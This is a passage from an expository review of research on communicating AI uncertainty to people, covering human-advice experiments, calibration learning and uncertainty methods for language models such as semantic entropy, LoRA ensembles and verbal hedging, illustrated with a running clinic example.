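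Almost any classifier would pass that check, because a prediction is right when the true answer gets a probability above 0.5, and its squared error is then below 0.25. Software that assigned 99% probability to every answer it gave would produce the same pattern. The check therefore does not show whether the forest's probabilities were good.

A second experiment, with 600 people, compared four ways of showing the uncertainty. Half the participants saw a single probability and half saw the whole range across the altered copies, with each drawn either as a needle on a dial or as dots. The researchers had expected the range and the dots to work better, but neither made a significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.60 and p = 0.69). This suggests that a range around B's probability may add little for a doctor who can only say yes or no.

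Other results are mixed. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in the software but did not significantly improve their decisions.

Prediction sets have the advantage of naming the alternatives. In a preregistered randomized trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guaranteed hit rate. The length of a conformal set varies from case to case, so readers can see from it how uncertain each prediction is.

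*Designing Decision Support Systems using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,751 participants, who did better when they had to choose from the model's prediction set than when they could also answer outside it. A clinic should be careful about copying that rule. If its prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, doctors who must choose from them cannot be right for more than 90%, even when they notice evidence for a diagnosis outside the set.

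### Telling people which kind of uncertainty it is

The formula for the best weight implies that a person should react differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do so in two experiments on US house prices, each with 80 participants. Participants saw a home's number of bedrooms and bathrooms, its living space, and the median household income of the area. They estimated the price, read the software's advice, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers simulated the advice, which included an interval such as $97,000 to $103,000, so that they could control the uncertainty.

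In the first experiment, each participant priced 12 houses, and the stated uncertainty ranged from 3% to 90%. Half the participants read that it was "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and half that it was "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Everyone first took a tutorial on their kind of uncertainty, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check twice.

People relied less on advice as its uncertainty grew, but labelling the uncertainty as data or knowledge uncertainty had no detectable effect. At zero uncertainty, the fitted model gives a weight of advice of 0.88, and the label changes this by only 0.003. That small change is less informative than it looks, because the label has nothing to describe when there is no uncertainty. At a stated uncertainty of 60%, the model gives a weight of about 0.67 for data uncertainty and 0.57 for knowledge uncertainty.

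The growth of that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Its 95% interval runs from a gap about twice as wide to a very small one in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore compatible with the label making no difference, but also with people discounting advice considerably more when they hear that the software lacks knowledge.

These weights apply when a participant's first estimate lay outside the advised interval. When it lay inside, the weight was only about 0.3 and hardly changed with the uncertainty, apparently because participants took the interval as confirmation. Holstein and colleagues point out that a wide interval will contain more people's first estimates. Very uncertain advice can therefore leave people feeling that their estimates have been confirmed.

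The second experiment compared a combined display of uncertainty with a split one. Every participant saw an interval for each of 16 apartments. One group also saw separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty, each on a scale from "very low" to "very high", and saw every combination of ratings once. The average weight of advice was 0.48 for the combined display and 0.45 for the split one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.315).

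In the group with separate ratings, people treated the two kinds of uncertainty almost identically. Raising the rating from "very low" to "very high" reduced the weight people gave the advice by 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty and by 0.24 for epistemic uncertainty. The average weight was 0.88 when both ratings were "very low" and 0.18 when both were "very high". In the latter case, at least half the participants ignored the advice completely.

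Holstein and colleagues also found that the group with separate ratings more often rejected advice outright when one kind of uncertainty was high or very high. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) but not quite for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). They interpret the more frequent rejection as a sign that this group evaluated the advice more critically.

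A simpler explanation is the wording, since only one group read the words "very high" and the other had to judge the uncertainty from the width of an interval. Adding a third group that saw the combined uncertainty described in the same words would show whether the split or the wording led people to reject the advice. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so it is best treated as an idea for a further experiment.

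Participants in the first experiment were no worse off for treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, because the researchers shifted the middle of each interval away from the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty, whichever label it carried. At 40% uncertainty, the advice was 30% too high or too low under both labels. With a real model, ignoring the label would be a mistake, since noise that affects everyone's estimate is no reason to prefer one's own. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how much people relied on the advice and not whether they should have.

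The samples were also small for this purpose. With about 40 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half that size with the same probability would take about 175 people per group. Judging by how much its participants varied, the second experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.11 or more on the weight-of-advice scale, and its groups differed by 0.03.

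Recent conference studies had more participants but did not repeat the comparison. In the closest one, by Warren and colleagues, explaining the software's certainty did not significantly change how often people relied on it. In both studies, people responded to how much uncertainty there was and much less to where it came from.

Participants in the house-price experiments also had no way to act on the difference, because they could not ask for another valuation. The split is most useful for deciding whether to get one. An experiment that offered extra valuations at a price could measure whether the split helps people buy them for the right houses.

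### Several opinions instead of one

The clinic could show the doctor each model's answer instead of the summary figures. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers with 260 people in Japan. Participants made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one of three topics: whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. They answered, read each adviser's prediction with a short explanation, and answered again.

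Each adviser was a single decision tree from the same random forest, and each was right on exactly 70% of the cases. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own. With three advisers instead of one, their average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and their median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Their accuracy on reoffending did not improve significantly, and participants with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any topic.

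The next table shows how often people with three advisers switched to the panel majority's answer when their own first answer differed from it.

| Topic | Majority right, unanimous | Majority right, 2 to 1 | Majority wrong, unanimous | Majority wrong, 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

People switched to the panel's answer much more often when the panel was unanimous, but they did so about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When a single adviser dissented, people avoided many of the panel's errors but also missed many of its correct answers. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice.

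Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the switching partly to pressure to conform. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with a majority, but following a unanimous panel is also sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time. The statistical evidence for social pressure is thin. Tsuchiya and Baba compared reliance with participants' ratings of pressure and of the AI's intelligence in 18 combinations of topic, panel size and question. They found 3 significant correlations, and chance would produce about one.

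People had the most trouble using advice from five advisers when the advisers split three to two. Such advice did not significantly improve their accuracy on any topic. When they disagreed with the majority, they switched to its answer only 21% to 30% of the time, compared with 33% to 54% when they disagreed with a single adviser. Under the same assumption of independence, a three-to-two majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one adviser. Participants therefore seem to have given a narrow majority too little weight, perhaps because reading five conflicting explanations is tiring.

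This would matter for patient B, whose models are also split. The doctor might well fall back on her first impression. When the models agree, however, a doctor who treats five matching predictions as five independent second opinions will be too sure of the answer. Trees from one forest share their training data, as do networks that differ only in their random seeds, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

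The experiment also doesn't show whether separate opinions are better than an average, because no group saw a single answer that summarized the whole panel. People with three advisers may have improved because a majority of three trees can be more accurate than one tree, rather than because they could see the disagreement. Tsuchiya and Baba also tried giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone with 88 more people, and found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance.

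### When the software's confidence rubs off

An AI's stated confidence can change people's confidence in their own answers, although all these displays assume that the doctor's confidence is independent of the software's. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict incomes in three rounds of 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI that stated its confidence, and then alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's in the second round and stayed closer to it in the third.

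A well-calibrated person can become miscalibrated if their confidence drifts toward a model's. Suppose a doctor is right in about 70% of her cases and is 70% confident on average. If she works with software that is usually 90% confident, and her own confidence rises to 85% while her accuracy stays the same, she has become overconfident by 15 points. She would then override the software or skip a second opinion in cases where she previously would have hesitated.

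The drift also makes it harder to calibrate software to the doctor who uses it. This calibration requires the clinic to record the doctor's estimate before she sees the software's. But because the drift persists after the collaboration ends, her estimate for a new patient may already reflect the confidence the software showed in earlier cases.

Li and colleagues told some participants after each decision whether it was right. These participants' confidence moved less towards the AI's than it did for participants who got no feedback. Feedback evidently lets people judge their own accuracy without relying on the AI's confidence.

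### Learning to correct miscalibrated confidence

Feedback can also teach people to reinterpret an AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots 50 times. Each time, participants saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time, and participants received feedback and a cent for each correct judgement.

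Each participant saw one of four confidence scales. The table shows the typical confidence on each scale and the share of correct judgements at the start and end of the experiment.

| Scale | Typical confidence when the AI was right | Typical confidence when it was wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
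| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident scales as with the standard one. The reversed scale, on which high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, was much harder. In that group, 44% of participants were still right in at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The true share of people who failed to learn may be somewhat higher, because about 13% of people guessing at random would score above 60%.

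Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model based on log-odds. If the AI states a confidence c, the participant believes that it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is baseline trust, or how far the person shifts every stated confidence up or down. The number w is sensitivity, or how strongly the person responds to a change in the stated confidence. Someone who accepts the AI's stated confidence unchanged has b = 0 and w = 1. A negative w means that the person trusts the AI less when its stated confidence is higher.

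After each trial, the participant compares this belief with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The error g − v then changes both numbers:

1. b rises by a learning rate times the error.
2. w rises by another learning rate times the error times log(c / (1 − c)).

According to the fitted model, participants began with an average baseline trust (b) of about 0.6 and an average sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence (w) of about 0.69. When the AI stated 70% confidence, they therefore judged that it had a 77% chance of being right. If it was wrong, the error was −0.77. The overconfident group's learning rates after wrong answers were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so baseline trust would fall from 0.6 to about 0.25, while sensitivity would hardly change. People thus learned from such a mistake to trust the AI less in general, and they learned to pay more attention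 to its confidence mainly when it was right.

By the last trial, the overconfident group had reached about b = −1.9 and w = 2.8. The next table shows what this means for a participant with these average values. The last column follows from how the researchers generated the confidence scores.

| Stated confidence | Believed accuracy at the start | Believed accuracy after 50 trials | Actual accuracy |
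|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | 0% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | 100% |

People had corrected most of the error at 50% stated confidence but still trusted the AI too much at 70%, where right and wrong answers overlapped. The overlap was deliberately small, so an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time by finding one cut-off and believing the AI only above it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn where to put a cut-off, but weaker evidence that they could learn the finer correction needed with real software, where many right and wrong answers come with the same stated confidence.

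When the scale was reversed, people who learned this ended with an average w of −2.15. Those who did not ended at 0.01, so they had come to disregard the confidence. The same could happen in a clinic whose software is most confident on unfamiliar patients, as the single network was on the Greek course. Some doctors would probably ignore the uncertainty figure altogether, even for the familiar patients for whom it is accurate.

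Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can recalibrate the AI's confidence themselves, designers could accept more miscalibration. For most clinics, correcting the software seems better. A clinic needs cases with known outcomes to teach its doctors to recalibrate, and it could use the same cases to correct the software once for everybody. Doctors who have learned to compensate also have to stop doing so when the software improves. Otherwise, someone with the values above would read an accurate 50% as 13%.

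### Trust that depends on recent cases

Feedback can also distort how much people rely on a model. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. For each patient, they saw a simulated program's diagnosis and its calibrated confidence, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the program. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they refused 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

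Some of this is reasonable, since doctors could judge the accuracy of the percentages only from experience. But the software's calibration stayed the same throughout, so a run of lucky or unlucky cases could change their trust without making the percentage for the next patient any more or less reliable. The figures are correlations from a small number of doctors (the researchers recruited 20 per condition), and those who trusted the software more may have differed in other ways.

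Srinivasan and Thomason then had the software give reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was high. Across the tasks for doctors and for lay people, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. To use this method, a clinic would have to keep asking doctors how much they trust the software, because the researchers could not reliably infer trust from people's behavior.

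### Could people learn without feedback?

Li and Steyvers gave feedback within seconds, and they acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if it came late or never. In their model, people could not learn without outcomes, because both updates depend on the outcome g. The values of b and w would stay where they started, and a doctor would go on reading a stated 50% as 65%. The results on self-confidence also support this, since people without feedback moved closer to the AI's confidence.

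Doctors can instead use their own judgement of the case, which the dot experiment excluded. A doctor who is sure of a diagnosis can notice when the software confidently gives a different one. She could learn from this that the software is overconfident in cases she understands well, but she would learn little about the cases where she needs help. The comparison can also mislead her, because if her own confidence has drifted towards the software's, their growing agreement will look like evidence that the software was right.

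Feedback in a clinic is often incomplete as well as slow. If doctors follow up only the patients they treat, they will learn about the software's false alarms but not about the diseases it missed. If unfamiliar patients make up 1 in 100 cases, a doctor would also have to see 5,000 patients to encounter 50 unfamiliar ones. The clinic could instead have her practise on past cases with known outcomes, including many more unfamiliar patients than she would normally see. It would need to tell her about the different mix, because otherwise she would expect unfamiliar patients and software errors to be more common than they are.

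## Uncertainty in the answers of language models

A doctor can also describe a patient to a language model and ask for a diagnosis. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities resemble a classifier's predictive distribution, but most of the earlier methods need changes to work on written answers.

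The most effective language models are so large that keeping an ensemble of five in memory is impossible in many settings (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023, *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*). Training five from scratch is even less feasible for a clinic.

Free text also makes uncertainty harder to estimate. A classifier divides its probability among a short list of diagnoses, while a language model spreads it over an enormous number of possible sentences. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.005, even though the longer answer may be no more uncertain.

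Different sentences can also mean the same thing. A model that hesitates between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" is unsure only about the wording.

### Ensembles of small added matrices

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes ensembles affordable. It is a way of adapting a trained language model to a new task without changing its original weights. For each large weight matrix W, the engineer trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the two together contain only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. To build an ensemble, the engineer

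1. loads one pretrained model and freezes its weights;
2. gives each member its own B and A, usually with random numbers in A and zeros in B;
3. trains each pair separately on examples of the task;
4. runs a new question through the model once with each pair, and compares the predictions.

A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Five separate copies would need 70 gigabytes, but one copy with five such adapters needs about 14.3 gigabytes. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph found that ensembles of such adapters consistently improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

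The members of an ensemble are different models, so their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) interprets the members as samples from an approximate posterior, and applies entropy measures to a 7-billion-weight model on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the answers come from a fixed list, the software can calculate mutual information as it did for the clinic's five models.

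But the ensemble captures only uncertainty about the adaptation. All the members share the pretrained weights, and because B starts at zero, they start with identical predictions. If pretraining taught the model a false fact that the new examples don't address, the members will probably all repeat it.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem and needs only one model. The method, from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), has three steps:

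1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

In the second step, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go in the same group only if each follows from the other. "Migraine with aura" implies "migraine", but not the reverse, so the two count as different answers.

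Suppose the doctor describes a patient with headaches and the software samples ten answers.

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Migraine" | 3 | Migraine |
| "The patient has migraine" | 2 | Migraine |
| "These are migraine headaches" | 1 | Migraine |
| "Tension headache" | 2 | Tension headache |
| "A tension-type headache" | 1 | Tension headache |
| "Cluster headache" | 1 | Cluster headache |

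The three meanings have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1.30 bits

Treating the six wordings as separate answers would give an entropy of 2.45 bits. If the model had given ten different wordings of "migraine", the entropy of the wordings would be 3.32 bits, but the semantic entropy would be zero. The original method adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in each group, but counting answers is simpler and doesn't require those probabilities.

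*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric part of the usual split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because it takes a single model as given. Measuring the epistemic part would require averaging over many plausible models, and that average is very hard to estimate when each model has billions of weights.

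The label "aleatoric" sounds odd for a question of fact. If a model gives three different years for a drug's approval, the answers vary because the model did not learn the date, since nothing about the approval was random. The request "Name a common painkiller" can also produce high semantic entropy, even if every answer is right. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answers varies but does not identify the cause.

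An engineer can estimate the epistemic part of the uncertainty by combining semantic entropy with adapters. The uncertainty is entirely epistemic if one adapted model always answers "migraine" and another always answers "tension headache", and entirely aleatoric if each model gives both answers equally often. With five adapters and ten samples from each, each question requires generating 50 answers.

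### Errors that repeat

Sampling fails to detect a mistake that a model makes nearly every time. Suppose the patient's headaches come from a brain tumour, but the model answers "migraine" with a probability of 0.98. Ten samples will all be "migraine" 82% of the time, giving a semantic entropy of zero. A hundred samples would probably include one or two other answers, but so would a hundred samples from a model that gave the correct answer with the same probability.

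These errors limit what the clinic can achieve by discarding answers that vary. Suppose it tests the model on 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in all ten samples | 630 | 70 |
| Different meanings | 120 | 180 |

Accepting only the consistent answers cuts the error rate from 25% to 10% but also rejects 120 correct answers. A stricter threshold would not lower the error rate further, because the 70 remaining errors all have an entropy of zero.

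Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that this difficulty is general. They collected published results on how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On realistic factual questions, most methods scored 70% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 79% over 30 combinations of model and task. The imaginary model above would score 78%, counting ties as half.

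In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong, and its confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. If the ranking is right 85% of the time, it still has to withhold about 28% of them, and that share falls below 5% only when the ranking is right at least 95% of the time. The published results come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may do better. Yona and colleagues conjecture that it may be impossible to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they have no proof.

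### Reading uncertainty from inside the network

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as writing one. A probe is meant to provide the same information from a single pass. It is a small classifier that predicts some property of the answer from a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a question. To train one, an engineer samples answers to a few thousand questions, calculates the semantic entropy for each question, and fits the probe to predict whether the entropy will be high or low. The software can then make this prediction for a new question from the activations alone.

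Such a probe estimates semantic entropy, so it does not isolate epistemic uncertainty either. It also gives low scores to errors that the model repeats every time, because those errors had low entropy in the probe's training data.

An engineer could instead train the probe on whether each answer was right. In principle, this could catch repeated errors, if the activations for false answers differ from those for true ones. Some researchers think that language models represent truth internally and that current probes are too crude to find it. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for obscure facts, and they point to several studies in which truthfulness probes generalized poorly to new kinds of questions. A clinic that uses such a probe should therefore test it on the clinic's own questions rather than rely on its accuracy on general knowledge.

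### Asking the model how sure it is

The method that needs the least computation is to prompt the model for a confidence rating. This rating, given in words or as a percentage, is called verbalised confidence. It adds one sentence to the output, and the method works even when the developer keeps the network's internals secret.

A language model generates "90% sure" in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that the number matches how often the answer is right. The number also combines every source of doubt. A reply of "60%" could mean that the question is ambiguous, that the outcome depends on chance, or that the model learned too little about the subject. Verbalised confidence is therefore not a measure of epistemic uncertainty, although lack of knowledge may lower it. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, such reports take little computation, but their calibration varies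 widely between prompts and gets worse on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

A related method is to ask the model whether its own proposed answer is true and read off the probability it gives to the token "true". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for short answers, and cites evidence that such internal probabilities are more accurate than the confidence a model states when prompted.

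Training models to follow instructions may cause part of the problem. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models are well calibrated after pretraining on text and become overconfident during this later stage. They also cite work in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, expressed their confidence better than other models. However, extended reasoning often increased the number of factual errors.

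Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. It is important to read the two together because better answers alone can reduce calibration error on a hard benchmark. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 10% of them right. Its calibration error is 80 percentage points. If a newer version gets 60% right and still always states 90%, the error falls to 30 points, but its confidence remains useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

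A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. Yona and colleagues plotted results for leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most models rarely declined and made many errors. The models that more often declined made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. None came close to answering most questions with few mistakes.

Conformal methods offer firmer guarantees. For a language model, they either return a set of sampled answers that contains an acceptable one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, or decline to answer. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, these methods still work only in narrow settings. Semantic entropy and verbalised confidence can be useful signals, but neither has a guarantee that holds when the model, prompt or subject changes.

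### Do words of doubt match the spread of answers?

Even if a model cannot detect its errors, its wording could reflect how much its answers vary. Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

In the headache example, six of the ten answers were "migraine". A faithful reply would be "probably migraine, but possibly tension headache". Suppose the model instead writes "The patient has migraine", which readers take to mean 95% certainty. That is 35 percentage points above the 60% agreement among the answers, and an engineer can measure this gap without knowing the right diagnosis.

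Current models do poorly by this standard. Yona and colleagues cite their 2024 work, in which leading models typically used confident language even when their sampled answers conflicted. They think the problem is solvable because the model contains all the necessary information, and they report promising results from special prompts, further training and direct changes to activations.

However, a training example that teaches a model to write "I'm not sure" about a fact is wrong if the model has already learned the fact, and may become wrong if the model learns it later in training. The model may also learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. This would look like faithful uncertainty, but the hedging would not depend on how much the model's answers vary.

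Yona and colleagues propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence, so that a hedged error becomes a hypothesis for the reader to check. Errors that a model repeats consistently would still be stated with confidence, because a model that always answers "migraine" reflects its own certainty accurately when it sounds certain. Hedging also doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers, so it helps patients only if doctors check the hedged answers.

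### How readers respond to hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an imaginary AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could use other sources. For two of the AI groups, the search engine hedged on half of its answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

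| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willing to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased the accuracy of their answers. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. People without the AI were the most accurate, probably because the AI was wrong half the time and nearly all of them searched the internet themselves.

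The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges could not have shown people which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without one, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful in general, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. A model that hedged mainly on its wrong answers might help more.

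The wording also affected what people thought caused the doubt. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed them to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The second group more often thought that the question was hard or that the sources conflicted. A clinic could therefore write "I don't have enough information about this" for epistemic uncertainty and "doctors cannot predict this reliably" for aleatoric uncertainty. It would first have to test whether readers understand the phrases that way.

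Steyvers and colleagues studied how well readers can judge a model's answers from its explanations. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The models' internal confidence, which participants did not see, was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, and their estimates were generally too high on the multiple-choice questions.

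In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People were more confident when the opening words expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the opening words happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than estimates based on the models' ordinary explanations. This supports matching hedges to confidence, but only indirectly, because no participant used a model whose hedges were consistently reliable.

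On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves. Matching the hedges improved their judgements of the model but did not make their own answers more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge seems most useful to people who have another way to find the answer, like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, who could look for evidence elsewhere.

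### Marking doubt within an answer

A long answer may contain both well-known facts and guesses, so a single hedge or percentage for the whole answer can hide which parts are uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing uncertainty for parts of an answer helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one number for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a number for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

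| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting single words made people agree with the model more often, and the other two displays made them less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked the answers less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

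Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. However, accuracy did not improve, so the results do not show that people's judgements were better. In a fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues found a similar drop in checking when people saw explanations.

The experiment also varied how uncertainty was estimated, along with the level of detail. The figures for whole answers and reasoning steps were the model's verbalised confidence, while the highlights came from token probabilities. A word may therefore have been highlighted only because the model could have used an equally good synonym, a problem that semantic entropy avoids. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the differences as realistic, since each level of detail requires its own method. The study is useful evidence about these three displays, but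 it cannot show whether the level of detail itself caused the effects.

Participants in the 2026 study had less over-reliance to correct than Kim and colleagues' participants, which may explain why the uncertainty display brought no improvement while first-person hedges did. Even without the display, they agreed with the model only 67% of the time, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with the unhedged AI 81% of the time. Many in the 2026 study said they already knew that AI makes mistakes.

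### Models that ask for missing information

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fits conversations poorly. A classifier has to work with the record it receives, but a conversational model can ask for more information. Suppose a doctor asks for the right dose of a painkiller without giving the patient's age, and the model gives the adult dose in half of its sampled answers and a child's dose in the other half. More training data would not settle which dose is right, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but the doctor could remove it by giving the patient's age when the model asks.

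Users' questions often lack information needed to answer them. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches were ambiguous. For example, the first Harry Potter film's release date depends on the country. They also report that the best model in one comparison, a version of GPT-3.5, recognized ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human judges found only 53% of follow-up questions helpful. These figures are several model generations old, but giving models more knowledge would not solve the problem, because only the user has the missing information.

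They propose that a model should first ask about whatever would most reduce its uncertainty, provided the user is likely to know the answer. If doubt remains, it should explain in plain language which answers are possible, why it cannot choose between them, and what would settle the matter. For the patient with headaches, it could write: "This could be migraine or tension headache. Does light make the pain worse?" This gives the doctor more information than "60% confident". But the list of possibilities has to reflect the spread of the model's own answers, rather than a standard list it could have copied from its training data.

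A model that asks too many questions will lose the user's patience, but if it never asks, it has to guess or cover every possibility at length. Some researchers would train models on recorded conversations to teach them when people ask for details. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that this could work for standard exchanges, such as filling in a form, but elsewhere they expect the model to ask customary questions even when the user has already answered them. They also accept that a number is better than an explanation when another program has to act on the uncertainty, for instance by referring every case above a threshold.

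The argument for asking users clarifying questions is stronger than the argument for dropping the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because the right response still depends on the kind of uncertainty. A model should ask the user when the question is ambiguous, search or refer the case when it lacks information, and state the odds when the outcome depends on chance. Yona and colleagues likewise argue that one confidence score is not enough, because "it depends on what you meant" and "I do not recall" call for different responses. This divides uncertainty more finely than the traditional split but serves the same purpose. It also fits Young's point that some uncertainty can be removed only with a different source of data, which in a conversation can be the user.

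The same choice arises with models that can search the web. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which search agents searched far more than necessary, and suggest that a model should search when its confidence is low. That would save time on easy questions, but a model that makes the same error every time would have high confidence and never search. For decisions as serious as a diagnosis, the clinic should require a search or a second opinion even when the model's answers all agree.
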